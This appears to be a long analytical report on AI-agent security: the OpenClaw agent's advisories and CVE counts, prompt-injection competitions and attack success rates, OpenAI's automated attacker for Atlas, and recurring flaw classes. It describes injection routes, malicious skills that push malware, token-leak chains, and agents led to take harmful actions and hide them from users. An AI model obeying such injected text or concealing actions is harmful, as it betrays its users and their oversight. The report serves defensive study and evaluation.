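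Many of the advisories describe recurring mistakes. Of the first 35 for message channels, 13 arose because OpenClaw checked a sender's display name or username, which people can change, instead of a permanent account number. Anyone who adopted an approved name could give the agent orders. For Telegram, the project had an automated test to confirm that approval by username worked. When the developers removed this feature, they kept the test and reversed the expected result.

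Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. But each channel had its own code and needed its own fix. The CVE Program counts flaws separately when they can be fixed independently, which supports counting these as 13 vulnerabilities with one root cause.

The command policy has a similar history. It assumed that a command could be judged by its text, but the operating system's shell can interpret the same text in unexpected ways. The researchers attribute the component's many advisories to that one assumption. They describe three ways around the policy, which developers patched separately in late February. One fix required a new module.

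OpenClaw's containers were also weak, because it passed their settings without checking them to Docker, the software that provides the isolation. Unsafe settings could give the agent access to the whole machine. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six.

Some flaws were also worse in combination than their individual ratings suggest. The agent could be led to send the gateway's access token to an outsider. Anyone holding the token could then change which commands were approved, and so run code on the user's machine. Each flaw in this chain was rated only moderate or high, and the developers fixed them all. The number of advisories and their severities would not reveal the chain.

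### Why so few advisories concern prompt injection

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection takes place. *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a flyingpenguin security blog post openly hostile to the project, sorted 119 advisories and assigned 3 to the model, nearly the same share.

The main reason is probably the project's own policy. According to an unofficial copy, OpenClaw's security policy for version 2026.2.19 listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope without qualification. What appears to be a later version of the policy excludes them unless they also bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. In September 2026, the *Security trust model* page of OpenClaw's documentation still included this rule in its list of findings that maintainers close without action.

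On its trust site, however, OpenClaw promises that "Nothing is out of scope". That sentence introduces a list of what the security programme covers, from the mobile apps to ClawHub, and the planned threat model includes prompt injection. The policy instead defines which reports count as vulnerabilities, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Still, a researcher who read only the trust site could work for days on an injection attack and then see the maintainers close the report.

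The exclusion is defensible. No patch stops prompt injection in general, so an advisory about it could not tell users which version to install. Another OpenClaw documentation page, *Prompt injection*, says the problem is unsolved and advises users to limit what the agent can do if someone steers it.

But with this exclusion, weak default settings can reduce the number of advisories while leaving users less safe. According to the documentation, by default OpenClaw runs commands on the user's machine without asking for approval, and sandboxing is optional. Suppose a commenter on the recipe blog hides text that makes OpenClaw run a harmful command. Under the default settings, the attack has no approval rule or sandbox to bypass, so the project doesn't count it as a vulnerability. It would count if the user had turned on approvals and the attack got around them.

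The project has described these defaults inconsistently. In May it said on its trust site that OpenClaw denied unlisted commands and asked the user first, but in its September documentation it described running them without a prompt as intentional. The default may have changed in between, or one of the pages may be wrong.

The way researchers count advisories also makes prompt injection less visible. Suwansathit and colleagues classify flaws both by component and by attack technique, including prompt injection, but they break down the full 470 only by component. The OSV advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a flaw that let a prompt-injected model change settings reserved for the user. The developers maintained the list of protected settings by hand and had not kept it up to date with the software. The attack crossed a boundary,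 so it qualified for an advisory, but a table like the one above would probably put it under the gateway. The security company Rapid7 lists a similar flaw, which the project fixed in version 2026.4.20.

The context-window advisories mostly involve text that developers had not considered a possible source of instructions. In four of them, OpenClaw passed details such as a Slack channel's description or a folder name to the model without marking them as untrusted. In another, a message from one agent session appeared in a second session as if the user had typed it. OpenClaw now labels such messages with their origin.

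*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines public complaints instead of advisories. The researchers, from York University in Canada, collected 358 issues labelled as security-related in the OpenClaw repository. They kept the 180, about half, that described a concrete concern. Of these, 43 were still open and 137 were closed. The researchers did not test whether each reported concern could be exploited.

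Akhond and colleagues also kept 162 of more than 25,000 Reddit posts. They assigned 521 weakness labels across these posts and the GitHub issues, of which 35.3% concerned access control and 16.7% injection. The injection group includes ordinary input-checking faults as well as prompt injection, so the 16.7% is not directly comparable with the 2.3% in the advisories. The ordinary faults were more typical of the GitHub issues, while Reddit users wrote more about prompt injection. This suggests that users worry about prompt injection even though the advisories mostly leave it out.

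### Competing totals

Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reported on 10 March that the OpenClaw repository's advisory page listed 255 disclosures. (GHSA is the prefix on GitHub's advisory numbers.) Gooding writes for Socket, which sells security tools. By October, vuln.today's page *Openclaw* listed 695 CVE records. Another tracker, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, is undated and covers only the package on npm, a large public library of JavaScript code.

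| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 255 | Disclosures on the repository's own page | Gooding |
| 15 April | 470 | Advisories filed since 31 January | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| April | 100+ | Advisories in public trackers, which also showed 10+ CVE records | Li and colleagues |
| Early May | 113 | OpenClaw entries in GitHub's wider advisory database | flyingpenguin |
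| 6 May | 413 | Published CVE records that name OpenClaw | flyingpenguin |
| Early May | 433 | CVE records according to a public counter | flyingpenguin |
| Not given | 401 | CVE records for the npm package | *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* |
| October | 695 | CVE records for OpenClaw and related products | vuln.today |

The totals depend on the source and the counting rules as well as the date. OpenClaw's own page showed 255 advisories in March, while GitHub's wider database had only 113 OpenClaw entries in May. Maintainers publish on their own page first, and Gooding describes advisories there that had not yet appeared in the database. Li and colleagues, whose April total is by far the lowest, acknowledge that other summaries reported larger totals under different rules.

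flyingpenguin found CVE numbers on 39 of the 113 database entries, so adding those entries to the 413 CVE records would count some flaws twice. The post's headline uses the counter's figure of 433, but the post doesn't explain why that figure is 20 higher than the number of records.

The 695 records in October include flaws in two separate products, ClawHub and OpenClaw Windows Node, which lets the agent act on a Windows computer. Someone who runs only the main program on a Mac would not need to worry about these flaws.

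### Advisories without CVE numbers

A maintainer can publish a GitHub advisory on their own, but getting a CVE number usually requires sending details to an issuer in the right format and waiting. Gooding writes that many projects now publish only the advisory and request a CVE number later or not at all.

The independent tracker *Threat intelligence* listed 297 OpenClaw advisories. Of these, 150 were for flaws that had a fix but no CVE number, and ten of those were critical. Companies often use scanners that look only for CVE numbers, and those scanners would miss these flaws.

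GitHub automatically alerts projects that use affected software, but these alerts don't close this gap because unreviewed advisories don't trigger them. Gooding cites a 2024 investigation from the University of California, Irvine, which found more than 213,000 unreviewed advisories in GitHub's database and fewer than six reviews a day. At that rate, GitHub would need about 95 years to clear the queue.

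VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities and can issue CVE numbers, called "dibs" on 170 OpenClaw advisories without CVE numbers, citing interest from its clients. In the CVE Program, an issuer can call dibs on a flaw to signal that it plans to evaluate it. VulnCheck had already contacted two maintainers. One did not respond, and the other replied that GitHub advisories were "fine at this stage, thanks".

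MITRE, which oversees part of the numbering system, rejected the request. It said that dibs applies to a particular vulnerability and can't be used to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a bulk request was probably the wrong format. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore called the rejection overly pedantic, since someone had offered to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL asked why the flaws needed CVE numbers when the advisories were already public. Bressers agreed that other identifiers may eventually replace CVE numbers, but said many organisations still ignore any flaw without one.

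VulnCheck still numbered flaws individually after the rejection. By 6 May it had issued 376 of OpenClaw's 413 CVE records (91%), compared with 34 from GitHub and 3 from MITRE. If VulnCheck had chosen not to issue them, the same flaws might have had only a few dozen records.

### Batches, duplicates and a theory about one tool

CVE records for OpenClaw often appear in batches. GCVE's *CVE-2026-31995* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-27566* (2026) describe different flaws but have the same publication time, 01:00 on 19 March. On 26 September, 17 of the records that vuln.today lists appeared within one minute. The developers had already fixed 14 of these flaws in version 2026.7.1, whose number suggests a July release. A chart of records by day would therefore show a spike in September, even though much of the repair work was finished well before then.

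Some entries also repeat others. The security vendor Corgea lists OpenClaw entries whose titles begin "Duplicate Advisory", which inflate any total that includes them. Other repeats may be unlabeled. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-22169* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-32010* (2026) describe almost the same way to bypass the approved-command list, using the same option of the same program. They appeared within two days of each other and give the same fixed version. They may be one flaw with two numbers, though nobody seems to have confirmed this.

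The largest batch in flyingpenguin's data is the 39 advisories that appeared on 17 April. Flyingpenguin argues that one person produced them with one automated tool. Many of the credits pair a known researcher with an account called KeenSecurityLab, which flyingpenguin believes is a placeholder. Another account, created on 9 April and with no other public activity, is credited as a tool on 20 advisories.

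The blogger infers this from circumstantial evidence and does not consider that the name may refer to Keen Security Lab, an established research team at the Chinese company Tencent. The credits do suggest that a tool was involved. Even if the theory is right, all 39 flaws could be real and separate. It would mainly be a reason not to treat them as independent discoveries.

The project tries to keep out weak automated reports. On its trust site, it asks researchers for steps to reproduce a flaw, evidence of its impact and advice on fixing it, and it gives low priority to reports without them. This presumably keeps some false reports out of the total, but it may also delay real ones from people who don't know how to fix the flaws they find.

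### Is OpenClaw unusually insecure?

Flyingpenguin concludes from the total of 433 that OpenClaw is "perhaps the worst software ever released in history". The number alone can't support this, but there is other evidence that OpenClaw's security was poor.

Many people left their installations open to the internet. According to flyingpenguin, the security company Bitsight found more than 30,000 exposed installations in late January. SecurityScorecard found 42,900 by 9 February, of which 15,200 had a flaw that let outsiders run code. The Register reported more than 135,000 three days later, 63% of them with no authentication. These figures are second-hand and come from different scans, so they are a poor measure of growth. The flyingpenguin post also presents the 63% figure as current in May. Even by the lowest figure, thousands of people had let strangers reach an agent with access to their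 files.

Attackers could sometimes reach an agent even when it was kept off the public internet. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the firm Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an agent running on the visitor's computer. The visitor did not have to click on anything or install a browser extension.

The same kinds of authorisation flaw also keep coming back. According to flyingpenguin, the flaws from February mostly stopped appearing after a fix, but those from April came back with each new service OpenClaw connected to, because developers wrote the permission checks for each one by hand. The Texas A&M study supports this, since advisories for message channels rose from 35 in its February snapshot to 119 in April. The problem continued in September, when at least 11 of 17 records published together described someone with limited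 access reading or doing something reserved for the owner, an administrator or other approved users.

Malicious skills on ClawHub caused harm that the advisory totals barely reflect. A skill is a folder of instructions for the agent, and OpenClaw trusts those instructions as much as the user's own. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in early February and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. According to flyingpenguin, 335 of these belonged to a single campaign, which mainly spread software that steals data from Macs. Li and colleagues put the later total at 1,184. At the time, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill.

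Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that posed as a tool for stock prices. It led the agent to tell users that they first had to install another program, which was malware. Users ran the malware outside OpenClaw, so the command policy could not block it. A malicious skill is an attack rather than a flaw in the product, so it need not add to the number of advisories.

All this makes a strong case that OpenClaw was badly designed for security, but it is harder to show that it was less secure than other agents. OpenClaw became famous within days and its code is public, so researchers had a reason to search it for flaws and an easy way to do so. The project also publishes the flaws they find. GitHub's database largely leaves out closed products such as Comet, so OpenClaw would look worse than they do even if it were equally secure.

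The total also mixes serious flaws with minor ones. GitLab's *GHSA-ccx3-fw7q-rr2r* (2026) covers code that could set aside memory for a file before checking its size. Many of the authorisation flaws matter only when several people share an agent and some should have less access than others. OpenClaw's documentation recommends one installation for each person or trusted team and doesn't support sharing between people who distrust each other. These flaws pose much less risk to someone who uses OpenClaw alone and lets nobody else message it.

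The total also doesn't show how many flaws remain open. For the 39 database entries with CVE numbers, the fix came out on the same day as the advisory or up to 13 days before it. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who used OpenClaw to build a tracker of its flaws, added the fixed versions to the tracker after other researchers warned that readers could mistake the counts for unpatched flaws. People who never update are still at risk, and nobody knows how many there are.

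The repeated mistakes and unsafe defaults are better evidence that OpenClaw is insecure than its number of advisories. Nobody has yet searched a comparable agent as thoroughly and counted its flaws by the same rules, so the claim that OpenClaw is unusually insecure is unproven.

### Known exploitation by late 2026

Public records contain little evidence that attackers have used these vulnerabilities. According to *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, none of the 401 flaws in the npm package were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited, though 11 had public exploit code. For the flaws published in the September batch, vuln.today reports no confirmed attacks.

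CISA also adds its own assessment to many CVE records. It found no exploitation of the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-53838* (2026), a June record of an agent's paired devices regaining more authority than the user had approved. It noted only a proof of concept for the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-32008* (2026), a record from March.

CISA often makes these assessments very early. It recorded its decision on one of the flaws published on 19 March about 15 hours after the record appeared, when attackers had had little time to use it. CISA can also miss attacks on private computers, where victims may not notice them. The malicious skills are the clearest evidence that criminals targeted OpenClaw users, and those attacks didn't need any of the vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue.

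## Tests that repeat attacks and measure how often they succeed

Some testers repeat attacks many times and report how often they succeed. A list of flaws shows that an attack worked at least once, but not whether it works half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Repetition is useful for prompt injection because a model can respond differently to the same text, and even correcting a spelling can change the result, as it did with one Comet exploit. By contrast, one attempt was enough to confirm that copying an approved name no longer worked after OpenClaw's developers stopped approving senders by display name.

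### What an attack success rate measures

If hidden text on the recipe blog makes an agent leak the user's email in 3 of 200 attempts, the attack success rate is 1.5%. This rate means little unless the testers hold five things constant and report them.

An attack's success rate depends partly on the task and the attacker's goal. An agent that summarises one page has fewer chances to go wrong than one that handles a whole inbox, and making an agent misreport an oven temperature is easier than making it email a stranger. The number of attempts matters because some testers report the share of single attempts that succeed, while others report the share of targets that fail at least once in 100 attempts. Testers also need to say which safeguards were on, since a product may add filters and confirmation prompts to the model.

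The last is the judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. One judge might count an attack as successful as soon as the agent opens the email tab. Another might count it only if the email reaches the attacker, and a third only if the user would notice nothing wrong.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in *red-teaming*, or authorised attacks, against AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked 22 models from eight developers without knowing which was which. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk's assistant that must not reveal other patients' records. AI systems judged the attempts first, and human experts handled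 appeals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets, helped sponsor the competition.

In one competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts. More than 62,000 succeeded, which works out at 3.4%. The paper on the competition gives a higher main figure, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably include several attempts. It also reports a rate of 100%, because every model failed at least once in every scenario.

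Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, so the overall rate depends heavily on which kind participants chose. If they had split their sessions evenly, the overall rate would have been about 16% with the same models. The organisers also warn that joining late may have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3.

Those models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mostly historical. The organisers also kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and most models failed nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

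### A successor that required concealment

Gray Swan ran a follow-up in late 2025, limited to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the answer from 0 to 10. The organisers based the pass mark on earlier competitions and did not tune it for this one.

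Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. But at least one attack on Opus succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, so counting the scenarios where an attack worked makes Opus look much weaker than the 0.5% rate does.

These rates depended considerably on what counted as success. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Without the concealment requirement, Gemini's rate would have roughly doubled and Opus's would have roughly quadrupled, though from a much lower level. The rates also depended on which attempts were counted. Participants could watch an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attempts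 succeeded.

The difference between this 3.2% and the 27.1% for indirect attacks in the earlier competition doesn't show that agents became safer, because the models, scenarios, denominators and definitions of success were also different.

The success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. An expert's success rate against Opus could well be higher than 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They reason that participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The one-turn limit also excludes slower attacks, and Chu found no benchmark for those that unfold across several sessions, such as planting false notes in an agent's memory.

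Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, but no Google employees did. Google's model had the worst result, but favouritism is an unlikely explanation because Gray Swan gave the models random names for each participant.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, rounds took place in 2026 up to August. A new three-week contest offers prizes for indirect attacks on agents as their vendors release them. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but Reflection is also a sponsor.

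### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Competitions are expensive, so developers often run a fixed test set of existing attacks against each new model. Every model then faces the same test, but a real attacker can watch how the agent responds and revise the attack. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that tests must keep changing because attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

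A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because developers may have trained the model or tuned a filter on the same or similar attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating lab the attacks aimed at its own models. This helps the labs fix weaknesses, but it also makes a later good score on similar attacks weaker evidence of security.

The test set may also consist largely of attacks that worked on weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against 15 models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A set drawn mainly from attacks on Qwen would therefore make Opus look almost immune to attack.

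The public part of this collection contains 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but against none of the closed models, so those closed models would score close to zero on it however vulnerable they were to other attacks. *CT0* (2026), a report on a model built for cybersecurity, used the set and warned that it does not represent what a deployed agent would face. The report also counted the actions a model requested in its first response, without any software carrying them out.

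Results for a single defence can vary just as much. In *PIArena* (2026), on one set of questions about documents, a defence called PISanitizer reduced one attack's success rate from 28% to 1%, but reduced that of the strongest attack in the comparison only from 99% to 75%. Another defence, Attention Tracker, stopped every attack, but its score for useful answers was zero even without an attack. A low attack success rate is therefore of little use unless testers also measure whether the agent still does its job.

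The benchmark from the 2025 competition may no longer be a useful test of the newest models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results on 19 of the benchmark's scenarios, reports that attacks on Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of 0.1% with a single attempt and close to zero even with 100. Much of this is probably real improvement, since earlier models did far worse on the same kind of test. But the attacks were written for older models, and someone attacking Mythos Preview directly could try something else.

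Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security. Zou has an interest in this claim, because Zou's employer, Gray Swan, runs the competitions that would replace those benchmarks. But Perplexity's tests with revised injections support the claim.

### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

Software can also adapt the attacks. On 22 December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described a language model that the company had trained to attack its own browser agent. The model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it. The model then receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and can revise the injection several times before finalizing it. It learns by being rewarded for attacks that work.

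This attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and that it could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting dozens of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it.

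OpenAI's account gives no success rates from before or after the update. It is good evidence that the company was searching hard for attacks, but it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. Wang and colleagues reported frequent leaks from Atlas in June 2026, but their result doesn't prove that the update failed, because there is no earlier rate from the same test for comparison.

Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido doubted this approach. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes him as saying that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wanted clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Developers can use both testing and limits, and a limit in the browser's code would also contain attacks that no automated attacker had found.

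### Success rates in system cards

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from a summary of Anthropic's June card by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), and the figures for GPT-5.6 come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

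| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface without safeguards, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with safeguards, up to 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
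| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6% within a single document. A company that wants the model to operate a graphical interface would learn almost nothing from its perfect score in coding. One of the two GPT-5.6 figures is about 75 times the other, and the higher one matters more for agents that read email and web pages. TechRepublic points out that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

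The cards from September 2026 describe further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The card also warns that the model is, in some circumstances, more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls that model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

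Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, its card for Gemini 3 claimed only relative improvement. In an outside test, Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks against Gemini 3 Pro. It followed 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supports the claim of improvement, at least for those attacks.

A developer also decides which result to put first. In June, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, objects in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be true, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. Simula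 found a similar pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

### What a small rate means over many attempts

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

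1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
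| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

*AgentCanary* (2026) likewise argues that, for agents in general, even moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents act more often. But only content that contains an attack counts as an attempt, so reading 1,000 harmless pages does not add to this risk.

The formula also helps separate the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of repeating it. In Perplexity's tests, revising the injections over as many as 64 attempts raised the success rate from at most 4% to between 31% and 95%. But 64 independent attempts with a 4% chance each would succeed at least once about 93% of the time, even if the attacker never revised anything. Extra attempts could therefore account for much of the rise, at least for the weakest models.

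### What a clean result means

If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the attack may still work occasionally, as with Brave's retests of Comet. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set the 95% confidence upper bound on the success rate at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*.

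Even if all 300 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A product with a perfect score in 300 trials could therefore still be one that a patient attacker would probably break.

For Opus 4.6 in the coding environment, 200 attempts without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%. The bound on the average rate would be lower if Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of several scenarios. Smaller tests give much higher bounds. In their study of seven browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner repeated a failed request at least three times. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact calculation for four failures gives an upper bound of about 53%, so an agent that refused all four times might still comply about half the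 time.

### Where independence fails

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely quite true. For example, if each attempt against Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts and practically all within 200. The reported figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

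The likely reason is that an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose an agent never follows the injection on nine of ten tasks, and follows it 10% of the time on the tenth. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts about a 63% chance that an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task will succeed at least once. The true chance is about 10%, because the attack can work on only one of the ten tasks. This is a good reason for testers to publish measured results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts rather than leave readers to calculate them from a single rate.

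Attackers who learn cause the opposite error, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. In the successor competition, Dziemian and colleagues saw successes against some models rise faster after participants discovered reusable attacks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one person worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A vendor can lower the success rate again by blocking an account after repeated attempts or by fixing the weakness during the attack.

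Near-copies also make results look more precise than they are. For agents using ordinary tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. They removed exact duplicates, but many of the remaining attempts were variations on the same idea, and a few people contributed a large share of them. With different participants, the rate could easily have fallen outside that range.

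If testers run one injection 300 times and it always fails, the 1% upper bound on its success rate applies only to that injection, on that task and with those safeguards, and not to others an attacker might write. Testers learn more about an agent from 300 different attacks, if some of them come from people who have seen the agent's defences and tried to get around them.

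## Which kinds of flaw recur across the cases

Prompt injection is the best-known problem with AI agents, but five other kinds of flaw also recur in the six cases. The table sorts them by the trust boundary that failed, though only roughly, because one attack often crosses several boundaries. In Zenity's attack on Comet, for example, a stranger's text steered the agent, which then read files that had nothing to do with the task.

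| Boundary that failed | What goes wrong | Usual fix | How much the fix removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between text and instructions | The agent follows words in a page, message or file as if the user had written them | Training, filters and requests for confirmation | Many known attacks, but not the class |
| Between sites or accounts | Data from one site or account reaches another through the agent | A rule in the software about where data may go | The class, on the routes that the rule covers |
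| Authorisation | The software doesn't check whether someone may give an order, or checks the wrong thing | A login or permission check | One instance, unless every request goes through the same check |
| Commands and files | Outside text decides which command runs or which file opens | Strict limits on inputs, and a container around the agent | One instance, though a container limits the damage from others |
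| Memory | False or hostile content stays in the agent's notes and affects later tasks | A patch, then a clean-up of the stored notes | The way in, but not what an attacker has already stored |
| Add-ons | An extension, skill or MCP server misuses its access | Removal and tighter permissions | One add-on |

### Text taken as instruction

Zenity's attacks on five AI browsers in August 2026 needed only ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post. Notebookcheck reports that the victims did not have to click anything. The browsers come from five companies, so a mistake in one company's code can't explain all the attacks.

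Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the usual defences for this product, also known as Claude for Chrome. Anthropic trains the model on known attacks, scans the content the model reads for likely injections, and uses a classifier to compare each planned action with the user's request. On the company's current test, without the scanning or the classifier, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% succeeded against Opus 5. With both on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

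That is a large improvement, but a test in which no attack succeeds doesn't prove that prompt injection has been eliminated. In Anthropic's previous test, every attack against Opus 5 failed, even without the extra safeguards, but some succeeded when Anthropic switched to stronger attacks. The company calls prompt injection "a moving target". Zenity's demonstration also included Claude in Chrome, though Zenity may have used an earlier version.

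### Data that crosses between sites

Injected text does less harm if the agent can't carry data from one site to another. Atlas had no such limit in February 2026, when Roesner and Kohlbrenner got its agent to copy text from one site's frame into a form that sent it elsewhere.

The fix belongs in the browser's code. SOPGuard, for example, checks where data came from before the agent types it into a page. When the agent copies data directly, the browser only has to compare two origins. This check doesn't depend on recognizing an attack by its wording, so it also works against attacks worded in new ways.

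A rule like this can remove the whole class of flaw, but only on the routes it covers. The four-zone model from Trail of Bits is useful as a list of routes to check.

### Missing and wrong authorisation

Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, is an open-source platform for running teams of agents. In June 2026 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-59726, with the maximum severity score of 10. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that an attacker could run code in a Ruflo installation without logging in. The attacker could also read users' conversations and the keys to their AI accounts. Within 24 hours, the developers released a fix that locks the platform down by default.

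Ruflo lacked a check, whereas Anthropic's Dispatch feature had one that was too permissive. Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Dispatch also accepted an ordinary signed-in session on Claude's website. The endpoint security company Forever Security showed that a browser extension with access to that site could therefore make Claude Desktop run code. Claude's approval prompts did not stop the attack in the test. The researchers reported no real-world attacks.

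Anthropic told the researchers in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. In early November existing users still had access, and the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited. They also said that two other Claude features share the design, though they had not published tests of those. If they are right, the same kind of flaw would remain in those features after Dispatch is retired.

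A fix for missing authorisation can go further if every request has to pass through one shared check, which OpenClaw's message channels lacked.

### Commands and files

One recurring kind of flaw arises when software builds a command or file path from outside text without restricting it. In agents, the text often comes from the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-46725 in Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker could get a Langroid agent to write an expression that the software then evaluated as code, which could give the attacker control of the machine.

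The usual fix is to stop running the model's output as code, or to restrict what that code may contain. Either is difficult if people use the product because it runs code. When Ma and colleagues had AI repair tools try to fix flaws in software built around language models, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. Newer models would probably do better, but the result suggests that a patch can easily remove such a flaw by breaking the feature.

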